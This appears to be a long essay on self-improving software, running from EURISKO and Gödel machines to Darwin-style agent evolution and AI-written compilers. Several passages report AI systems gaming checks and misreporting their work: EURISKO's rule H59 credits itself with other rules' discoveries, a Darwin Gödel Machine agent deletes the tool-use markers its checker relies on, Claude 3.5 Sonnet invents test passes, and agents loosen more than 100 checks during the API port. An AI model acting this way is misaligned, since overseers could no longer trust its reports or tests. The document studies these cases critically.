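In elementary mathematics, which people had explored thoroughly, EURISKO considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 as interesting. Eleven were valuable new rules. One was to look for a fast way to reverse an operation before reversing it even once. It came after EURISKO had found that multiplying was quick but factorizing was slow. But EURISKO produced none of the powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory that Lenat had hoped for.

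EURISKO could also change parts of its own program, which was its closest approach to self-improvement but also what it did worst. It found that Lisp's EQ test, which checks whether two things are the same object in memory, could sometimes replace the slower EQUAL test, which compares their contents. Making this substitution in its own code occasionally improved the code but usually caused bugs. Lenat had also stored the main control loop as records so that EURISKO could improve it, and reported that its attempts "always resulted in bugs".

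### The rule that credited itself

One of the first rules EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what it did so well. He watched it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its Worth rose because of work that other rules had done.

EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any ordinary safeguard against the problem, so Lenat eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Another faulty rule, which recommended deleting every machine-written rule, was easier to deal with because EURISKO happened to delete it among the first.

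*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes such rules as capturing the criterion that scored them, much as some recent coding agents game their own tests. Protecting some code limited how far EURISKO could change its own criteria, which made it less open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense, but without that protection a rule could score highly without being useful.

### Why progress faded

Lenat documented AM's decline in detail. His 1983 paper was still optimistic about EURISKO, so there is less evidence about why it ran out of improvements.

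In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM had succeeded because Lisp suits mathematics. Many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another useful idea. As AM built on its discoveries, its definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of change seldom produced anything sensible. Changing rules this way worked poorly from the start, because many had conditions or actions more than a page long.

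To fix this, Lenat divided each rule among many specialized slots. Over six years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes to rules began to produce useful new ones again. This supports his explanation, although much else in the program changed during those years. *Beyond Fixed Representations* concludes that much of AM's apparent creativity came from how Lenat had encoded its concepts.

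In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) considered this explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one change away from AM's starting concepts, so even an exhaustive search would have found it. AM's more important achievement was to form concepts, such as number, that brought further discoveries within reach, but it could not keep doing so. A rule called CANONIZE replaced every item in a list with the letter T, which made all lists of the same length identical. Lenat recognized the results (T, TT, TTT and so on) as numbers and named them. CANONIZE worked by trying simple changes to lists and had nothing to work on once the items were all the same, so AM used it only once. Haase concluded that a discovery program halts unless it can use its new concepts as material for the next round of discovery.

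Lenat also came to see missing knowledge as an obstacle. Wikipedia's *Eurisko* reports that his frustration with entering knowledge for each new field led to Cyc, a long project to record everyday knowledge in a form computers could use. He hoped eventually to connect Cyc to EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's career. In 2008 he argued that EURISKO had lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. EURISKO could edit even the rules that edited rules, but he thought its edits were either blind or the product of simple procedures, and that each led to too few others. In the terms used for compilers, its feedback gain was below 1. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found quite plausible, and should at least explain why it was wrong.

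Lenat's theory explains why EURISKO needed so much help to enter a new field, but it explains less convincingly why progress would fade within one. In the fleet game, EURISKO had the complete rules and could simulate as many battles as time allowed. More everyday knowledge might have made its fleets more conventional, since Lenat thought its lack of common sense had helped it find unusual designs.

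Yudkowsky's explanation fits the edit to H12, which a programmer would probably have rejected without a trial. But "insight" describes what was missing without showing how to supply it, and some of that insight may be the knowledge Lenat wanted to add. Connecting EURISKO to Cyc would have directly tested whether more facts were enough. The explanation based on representation has the best support, because Lenat changed the representation and reported better results. Those results don't show that a good representation would be enough to keep the program improving, and Haase's analysis suggests that it would not.

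The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because researchers had not done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Haase's own program, Cyrano, could derive numbers and operations on them from set theory, as AM had. In 1987 he wrote that it had not advanced far enough to show how to choose between promising and useless concepts. This supports part of Lenat's account of AM, but doesn't test the fleet or circuit results.

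Lenat did not publish EURISKO's source code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complained that nobody had confirmed the results and that even the main loop was unclear from an introductory paper. It predicted that rebuilding the program would take a lot of invention, even with Lenat's more detailed papers to work from.

In November 2023, after Lenat's death, programmers found the code for AM and EURISKO in a public archive of old Stanford files, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*. The archive had kept his files behind a password during his lifetime. One programmer soon had EURISKO running "with almost no changes". seveno4's public copy of the code, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for starting the program but reports no new fleets, circuits or rules. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of the recovered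 AM files is much newer than the others and may not match them.

The code shows that EURISKO was a working program, which some readers of the papers had doubted. Nobody appears to have reproduced its main results. Rerunning the code would not be enough, because the original experiment included Lenat's decisions each morning about which rules to delete and which to reward. A useful replication would run EURISKO with and without a person making those decisions, and compare the resulting fleets.

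## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

EURISKO tried out changes to its own rules and code, and Lenat had to remove many that were useless or harmful. A program could avoid this by making a change only after proving that it would be an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a program in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

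### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One does the machine's ordinary work, such as steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. People also supply axioms that describe the computer's instructions, the machine's surroundings and the full text of both programs. A utility function scores the machine's expected performance over the rest of its lifetime and counts computing time against the score.

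The proof searcher writes candidate rewrites and tries to prove one kind of theorem about them:

expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

Once it has such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. If a rewrite would double the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the proof only has to show that the change will save more time over the machine's life than it takes to make. It doesn't have to calculate either utility. The machine may also replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

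The searcher finds proofs by running programs that write them, and it gives shorter programs more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, each extra instruction cuts a program's share of the time to a tenth. A three-instruction program that needs f steps to write its proof will therefore finish after roughly 1,000 × f steps of searching, and a 100-instruction program after roughly 10¹⁰⁰ × f. The multiplier does not depend on how hard the problem is, so the search is optimal by a common measure that considers only how running time grows with difficulty. On a real computer, though, the multiplier matters most. Schmidhuber put it at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for similar methods whose searcher cannot change. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher would be better, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find that proof.

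Schmidhuber also proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", in the sense that switching now is provably better than continuing to search. The utility of continuing to search already includes any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and in practice they must also describe the world correctly. It would hold even if the machine never found a rewrite.

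Some useful changes can't be proved useful, so the machine doesn't make them. Schmidhuber answered that people cannot do much about such changes either. But people often adopt a change without proof because they have tried it and it worked.

Nobody appears to have run a Gödel machine on a problem of practical size. Schmidhuber left open which theorems people should supply at the start so that the searcher would not have to prove them itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version remained elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, but the systems built on those agents no longer require proof.

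### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. No practical proof could show that a new tool would help such an agent, because the effect depends on how the model uses it. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

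1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own scaffold.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

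The choice of parent is random but favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent has solved a fraction a of its tasks and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks.

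Zhang and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix real problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. The table shows the best agent after 80 rounds, along with three restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
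| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best SWE-bench agent could view part of a file and replace a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose among them. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, which helps explain why the archive mattered, since without one a single bad change handicaps every later agent.

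The version in which the starting agent makes every change is the most informative about self-improvement. It still gained 19 of the full version's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so about 60% of the improvement came from trial and selection, without any improvement in the agent making the changes. The remaining gain is evidence that improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the restricted run cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds, so some of the difference may come from the extra spending.

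Choosing the agent with the highest score also exaggerates the gain, because some of that score is luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the system had not used, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%, a gain about two thirds as large as the original.

The SWE-bench agent also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. The Polyglot agent, developed with o3-mini, transferred poorly. It scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 36.8% and 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues took these results too as a sign of generality, but each gap is only about three exercises out of 225.

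### An agent that disabled its own test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the agents. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and made up the result without running it. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To measure this, the researchers had the scaffold add markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

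One agent scored 1.67 with a legitimate approach that included removing invented tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the code. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking program detected no problem even though the fault remained.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the checker did not prevent the gaming here, because it relied on markers from code that the agents could edit. Lenat had the same problem with the EURISKO rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries, and he solved it by making some of the code impossible for the program to modify.

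### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at producing improved agents. Wang and colleagues tested this in their 2025 work introducing the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that an agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44, and that the pooled score of its descendants was a better predictor, at 0.63 to 0.78.

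The Huxley system therefore chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose that agent A solved 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solved 40 of 100, while agent B solved 25 of 50 and its descendants 65 of 100. A has the better score, but B's family solved 60% of its tasks and A's only 47%, so the system is more likely to build on B. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing a family's potential exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems can only estimate that potential from test results. A newly written agent has no results yet, so *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tries to judge it by scoring the edit that produced it.

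*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but gave each parent more evidence. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failed task. The Mendel system can also show it another agent's attempt at the same task, or records from two tasks so that it can look for a weakness common to both.

Liu and colleagues compared the two systems using the same small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 task attempts each. On SWE-bench, the Huxley system raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel system raised it to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the Huxley system raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel system raised it to 93.2%. The two systems differ by only three of 60 tasks on SWE-bench, but their difference on Polyglot is harder to attribute to luck. The Mendel system's Polyglot score fell to 74.6% without the comparisons between agents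 and to 79.7% without the comparisons between tasks.

Its Polyglot agent also improved on benchmarks not used in the search. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, it scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the Huxley agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run many independent repetitions because of the cost.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

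In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and no agent could change them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made these instructions editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both agents.

This brought no clear advantage in coding, where the full Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It helped more with other work, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. On that task, the best hyperagents scored a median of 71.0% over five runs, while the original Darwin system, designed for coding, scored zero. After people rewrote its instructions for the task, the Darwin system reached 59.0%, which was not significantly different from what the hyperagents had achieved through their own changes.

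*Hyperagents* also directly tests whether a program had become better at improving other programs. The researchers took meta agents from finished runs on paper review and robot control and prevented them from changing further. Each then had 50 rounds to improve an agent for an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent's best results had a median score of zero, and the experienced meta agents did much better. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the experienced meta agents and very little from the task agents that came with them. These meta agents had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance.

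This is stronger evidence of recursive improvement than a rising coding score. But the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of what carried over may have been skill at fixing that problem. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an equal number of rounds does not guarantee an equal cost.

### Improvement without test scores

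Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed task scores from the self-improvement loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In each round of their system, ELITE, the current agent proposes seven improvements and builds each one in a separate copy of its code. Simple scripts reject any copy that doesn't compile or run. The model then reads the remaining versions, works out which changes are compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. In one case it combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with one that reported whether the command had succeeded.

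The researchers compared ELITE with two earlier systems, Darwin and Huxley, running all three on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and averaging the scores over three runs. Darwin and Huxley used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, while ELITE had no access to results on any of them.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
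| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The Darwin and Huxley agents gained more than 26 points on the tasks that had guided them and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks. Tuning to a particular test seems to explain some of this difference but not all of it, because ELITE's gain was also much larger on SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent may have been badly suited to that benchmark.

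When Ren and colleagues weakened the scaffold check by removing the scripts that reject broken code, the results were far worse, with an average score on SWE-bench Pro of 59.4%, slightly below the starting score. They also tried a version that tested all seven copies and kept the best. In a single run, it scored higher than ELITE on SWE-bench Pro, at 91.7%, but lower on the other two benchmarks.

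If an agent can improve its scaffold this much without seeing a task score, many of the improvements probably come from what the language model already knows about writing software. A compiler has no such knowledge, which is one reason it cannot devise new optimizations for itself. This kind of self-improvement may also be limited, because the agent could be using up ideas that the model had from the start.

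### What people keep fixed

These systems can rewrite their scaffolds, but they cannot change the model's weights. The researchers choose the tasks and the scoring method. In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but a new evaluator has to beat the old one on a fixed set of correct answers.

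With frozen weights, a better scaffold can only help the model make fuller use of the abilities it has, and how much it helps depends on the model. *Dalek* (2026) describes the results of STOP, a 2024 system that gave a code-improving program its own source code to improve. Over successive rounds, average performance rose when the program used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. A weak model can make the feedback gain k negative because each version is worse at producing the next.

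Some of the gains may also be available by simply making more attempts at each task. *Dalek* cites an experiment in which automatic changes to the scaffold did not consistently beat using the same amount of computing on more attempts. This matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine because making several attempts was one of its discoveries, and its better agents generally cost more to run. A fair comparison would let the starting agent use as much computing per task as the final one.

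Fixed tests also limit the process because a score cannot rise above 100%. The Darwin system stops using an agent as a parent once it has solved every task, because there are no failures left to learn from. Small sets of tasks make modest gains hard to detect. If an agent solves half of all such tasks, chance typically shifts its score on a sample of 60 by about six percentage points in either direction.

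A fixed score also gives the system no reason to improve anything the score leaves out. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program, revise it over several rounds, and then leave it to run without them. The agent does not change, so this is a narrower kind of improvement. The researchers told the agents to include checks that would show when the program's assumptions no longer held. They then altered the environment, for example by delaying an observation, and counted a program as failing if it lost more than half its usual score.

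OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote checks that missed 52% of the failures in an arcade game, 64% in a task that managed a simulated online service, and 89% in a task that compiled daily reports. In a survival game, the checks caught all eight failures. A one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half the normal number missed 7% of the failures in the arcade game and 8% in the online service. Yet when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm in the first three tasks. Some of those 169 failures came from programs that Codex had written without any checks.

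Cao and colleagues point out that the loop kept a new version only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded reliable checks. This is only part of the explanation, because a clearer instruction also helped. When the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in the arcade game and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

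### Do later rounds gain more?

If each improvement made the next one easier, gains should grow from round to round, at least until the agent had solved most of the tasks. ELITE provides useful data on this because it tested the agents only after a run had finished. In one run with DeepSeek, the starting agent solved 36 of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The first accepted update raised this to 49. The next four added a net three more, and the score fell twice along the way.

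Having fewer failed tasks left to fix only partly explains the slowdown. The first update eliminated 13 of 24 failures, or 54%, while the next four together eliminated three of the remaining 11, or 27%. If each gain were a constant fraction k of the one before, these totals would give a k of about 0.19. The fit is rough because the individual gains did not shrink steadily.

A second run, which started from a better-established scaffold and used Claude Opus 5.5, followed a different pattern. The first accepted update raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 44, the next two raised it to 48, and the last three raised it to 50. The average gain per update therefore rose from one task to two, then fell to about two thirds of a task. Gains did not keep growing in either run, and with so few tasks, the early acceleration in the second could easily be chance.

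The Darwin system's gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent made every change, but lasted longer when improved agents made the changes. This suggests that self-modification can postpone the slowdown. Zhang and colleagues stopped after 80 rounds and left open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

Scores from successive rounds can't show whether improvement compounds, because they measure how well each agent does its tasks, not how well it improves other agents. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same agent, receive the same budget, and produce successors for comparison. They found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, but only four had compared improvers this way. Evidence that improvement compounds would require a series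 of these tests in which the later improver's advantage kept growing. Without them, shrinking gains could mean that the improver has stopped getting better, or that it is still getting better but the remaining tasks are harder.

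## Compilers written by language models

The agents that rewrote their own scaffolds started with fairly small programs that already worked. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of agents write a much larger program, a C compiler, from scratch. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler's 100,000 lines in two weeks. At Anthropic's prices for the model, this cost just under $20,000. IBM's first FORTRAN compiler took 18 person-years, although its developers had to invent many of their methods.

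The agents wrote a compiler rather than translating C programs into machine code themselves. A language model can translate a program directly, but it may produce a different translation each time, and somebody would have to check every one. A finished compiler follows fixed rules, so when its developers fix a fault, it stays fixed for every later user.

### How the agents divided the work

Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler in Rust that was compatible with GCC, could compile the Linux kernel, and could produce code for several processor families. He also specified that the compiler should translate a program into an intermediate form, in which each variable receives a value only once, before writing machine code. This form makes many optimizations easier. He left the details to the agents.

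Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and a loop gave it the same instructions again whenever a session ended. No agent was in charge. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, Git, the program that managed the shared code, rejected the attempt and the second agent had to choose another task. An agent that finished a task merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file.

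The work took nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens (pieces of text, often a short word or part of one) and wrote 140 million. They wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line of the finished compiler, so most of their output was not in the final code.

Because each session started with no memory of the earlier ones, Carlini told the agents to keep notes on their progress. He put most of his effort into the tests, since an agent with a faulty verifier would solve the wrong problem. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes.

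Carlini also had to adapt the tests to the agents, which could not track time and would spend hours running tests. A quick option ran only a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got its own fixed sample, so it could detect when its changes broke something, and the agents' samples together covered all the files. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to keep such changes out of the shared code.

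### Finding one bad file among thousands

While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite. But the Linux kernel is one program made of thousands of files that have to work together, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's work.

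Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel. A new test program picked some files at random for Claude's compiler and gave GCC the rest. If the finished kernel worked, the fault was not in Claude's share. If it failed, the test program could give some of those files back to GCC and try again. Suppose that Claude's compiler gets eight files, A to H, and mistranslates only F:

| Build | Files for Claude's compiler | Result | What this shows |
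|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to H | fails | The fault is in A to H |
| 2 | A to D | works | The fault is in E to H |
| 3 | E and F | fails | The fault is in E or F |
| 4 | E | works | The fault is in F |

Each build after the first halves the number of suspect files, so even 1,000 would need only about ten more builds. Since the agents started with different random files, they found different faults and could work in parallel again.

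Halving doesn't work if the kernel fails only when Claude's compiler has translated two particular files. Once those files are in different halves, both builds work. For these cases Carlini used delta debugging, which tries different combinations of files to find the smallest set that still fails.

### What the compiler could and could not do

The finished compiler built a version of Linux 6.9 that started up on three families of processor: x86 (the Intel type), ARM and RISC-V. It also compiled several large programs, including the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. One of these was GCC's own "torture" suite. Carlini also lists its failings:

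- An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 KB for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 KB, so it hands this part to GCC. ARM and RISC-V do not have this problem.
- The agents' assembler and their linker, which joins the pieces of a program, still had bugs. Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- Some programs did not compile, so the compiler could not simply replace an existing one.
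- With all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with all of its optimizations off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, because fixes and new features kept breaking other parts of the compiler. He concluded that the compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Successive models had improved quickly, though. He had given the same project to earlier models in the series, and most had barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program.

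### A textbook design with slow output

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, examined the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He reports that the first major change laid down the basic architecture almost in one step, and that the design followed what universities teach and what GCC and LLVM already do. Some of the internal instructions have the same names as LLVM's. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project and called this remarkable progress, but saw "nothing novel" in it.

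He also found design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests rather than handle C in general, much like the sorting program that prints 1, 2, 3 whatever its input. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite, and the bug reports appeared to confirm this.

The lack of novelty is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem, because Carlini asked for a compiler that behaved like GCC, not a new kind of compiler. Lattner argues more broadly that agents do well when they can measure success, and that no test suite exists for an idea nobody has had. His argument is convincing for a new programming language or a new way of structuring programs, but less so for a new optimization, because existing tests can check the compiled program and a timer can measure the speedup. STOKE found unfamiliar instruction sequences this way without a language model.

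Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room" project because the agents had no internet access. They couldn't look up other compilers, but they could still draw on what the model had learned in training. Lattner thinks that the training data clearly included GCC and LLVM, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. SoylentNews' *Claude Opus 4.6 spends $20K trying to write a C compiler* quotes a critic who compared this to stealing a bit of every loaf in a supermarket and claiming to have made bread from scratch. Lattner found such criticism ridiculous, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Whoever is right about the ethics, the critics have a point about the price, because the $20,000 leaves out what people spent developing a design that the model largely knew already.

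The slowness of the compiler's output is easier to measure. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* is a satire in which the website, known for its processor tests, pledges to adopt the compiler for the good of the AI revolution, but its measurements are real. The site compiled the eight programs in the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark that use only C and ran them on Arm, AMD and Intel processors. The programs lost more than 70% of their performance on average compared with GCC's versions, which corresponds to taking over three times as long. The least affected program lost just under 35%.

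One cause is poor use of registers, which shows in a loop that repeatedly reads a number from a table and uses it as the position of the next number to read. GCC does each read with a single instruction. On the x86 processors, Claude's compiler used a chain of nine, which moved the position through several registers and out to memory and back. Some of the SPEC programs it compiled executed more than ten times as many instructions as GCC's versions. Deciding which values to keep in registers was a main concern of the FORTRAN team, and textbooks have covered it for decades. The agents' knowledge of standard methods therefore did not guarantee that they would apply them well.

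Chips and Cheese also gave both compilers a program that mixed incompatible types of data. GCC rejected it with an error message, while Claude's compiler compiled it without reporting an error. Tests that contain only valid programs would not reveal this fault.

### Copying the TypeScript compiler into Rust

By the autumn of 2026, newer models were working on compilers that people use every day. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare the type of data each variable holds, so the compiler can catch mistakes such as multiplying a name by a number. *Microsoft annonce la disponibilité de la version bêta de TypeScript 7.1* explains that until version 7 the compiler was itself written in TypeScript. Microsoft's developers then rewrote it in the language Go to make it faster. Microsoft (2026) reports that they kept the structure and logic of the old code so that the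 results would match, and that full builds typically became 8 to 12 times as fast.

In October, three months after that release, the programmer Theo Browne published tsc-rs, a Rust port of the Go compiler. His repository, under the name pingdotgg, describes the port as experimental. Antipov (2026), in *$24 047 за две недели*, reports that agents using Claude Opus 5.5 had a first working version in about 10 hours. They spent about two more weeks improving it, at a cost of $24,047. On 60 public projects, tsc-rs checked types about twice as fast as Microsoft's compiler. The newsletter AI Central reports a smaller speedup, of 1.61 times.

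The port passed every test that the agents had carried over from the Go version. AI Central counts 181,711 tests and Antipov 184,773, possibly because Browne updated the port between the two reports. AI Central gives 1.3 million lines of Rust for the finished port, while Antipov gives a slightly higher figure for an earlier attempt that Browne abandoned, so one of them has probably attached the figure to the wrong program.

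That earlier attempt used OpenAI's models, took several months, cost over $400,000 and reached only about 84% compatibility. Claude's cost $24,000, but Browne changed more than the model. Claude started from scratch and copied Microsoft's new Go compiler instead of the original one. Go and Rust both compile to machine code, so the Go version was probably a much better template for a Rust program. Nobody can say how much of the saving came from Opus 5.5 without a run in which the older models also copied the Go compiler.

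Schwenk (2026), in *tsrs*, describes another Rust port, "written entirely by agents", which cut the time his company needed to check its code from 80 seconds to 7. *Introducing tsrs* (2026) announced that the internet company Cloudflare and the toolmaker VoidZero were helping to develop it. They said the TypeScript team should keep sole control of the language, and that any port that did not follow the team's decisions closely would eventually become incompatible.

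A third compiler, tsz, suggests that copying a design is much easier than replacing it. Its developers also used AI models and Rust, but they designed their own type checker and added a layer to imitate TypeScript's behaviour. Project Zang's *tsz-core 0.1.9* lists 7,884 passes in 12,574 official tests, or 62.7%. The project's page, tsz-org, still warns users that its results may differ from TypeScript's. The comparison with tsc-rs is only suggestive, because the two projects used different tests and the developers of tsz worked with many models.

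### Why passing the tests may not be enough

Browne says he has not read the generated code, so confidence in tsc-rs rests on its tests. Another port by Claude suggests caution about relying on tests. According to *Claude переписал API, через который работает сам Claude, на Rust* (2026), Anthropic used agents to move its main API, through which other programs send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote the first version of the main code in a week. In April the new version passed about 98% of its tests but matched the old one's results on only about a quarter of real requests.

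Such a gap can arise even with sound tests, because a real request may depend on many features at once. If each feature has a 2% chance of being wrong and a request uses 70 of them, the chance that all are right is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%. In this case, Claude had also loosened more than 100 checks while moving the tests to Rust, so those checks could no longer catch errors reliably.

Anthropic's engineers stopped relying on the test suite and instead sent real requests to both versions, comparing the results at every stage. Agents fixed the differences, and engineers reviewed each change. One agent made the results match by copying a missing tool description into the new version's files, and a developer rejected the change. The agent's shortcut resembles that of the self-improving agent that deleted the markers in its own test.

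The Rust rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and translates TypeScript into it, avoided one of these problems. Willison (2026) quotes an explanation that Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, although Bun itself was written in the language Zig. The same tests could therefore run on both versions without an agent having to translate them. Rust's compiler was a second verifier, because it rejects many of the kinds of memory error that had occurred in the Zig version.

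The tests for tsc-rs had to move from Go to Rust, so a perfect score on them is weaker evidence than it would be for Bun. Running both TypeScript compilers on 120 public projects gives better evidence. Antipov reports that the outputs differed only because of known problems or because the Go compiler's own output depended on the order in which it did its work.

Good tests don't guarantee that a program is ready to release. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, reports that the rewrite cost $165,000 over 11 days in May, but that Bun's developers had not released the new version by 27 July. Bun had then gone 11 weeks without a release, and its longest recent gap before that was six weeks. The number of open code changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. This suggests that the agents were proposing changes faster than the project could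 deal with them, but it doesn't measure how many faults the new version had, because the changes may have been repairs, improvements or duplicates.

### What people had already supplied

Carlini's instructions were short because each requirement referred to something people had already built. GCC dates from 1987, so "compatible with GCC" stands for nearly 40 years of decisions about how a C compiler should behave. Browne needed even less of a specification, because Microsoft's compiler already defined everything the port should do.

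| What the project needed | Claude's C compiler | tsc-rs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The C language and GCC's behaviour | Microsoft's Go compiler |
| Design | Standard methods from earlier compilers | The structure of the Go compiler |
| Tests | Existing test suites, and Carlini's additions | The Go compiler's tests |
| Program to compare with | GCC | The Go compiler |
| Compiler for the finished code | The Rust compiler | The Rust compiler |

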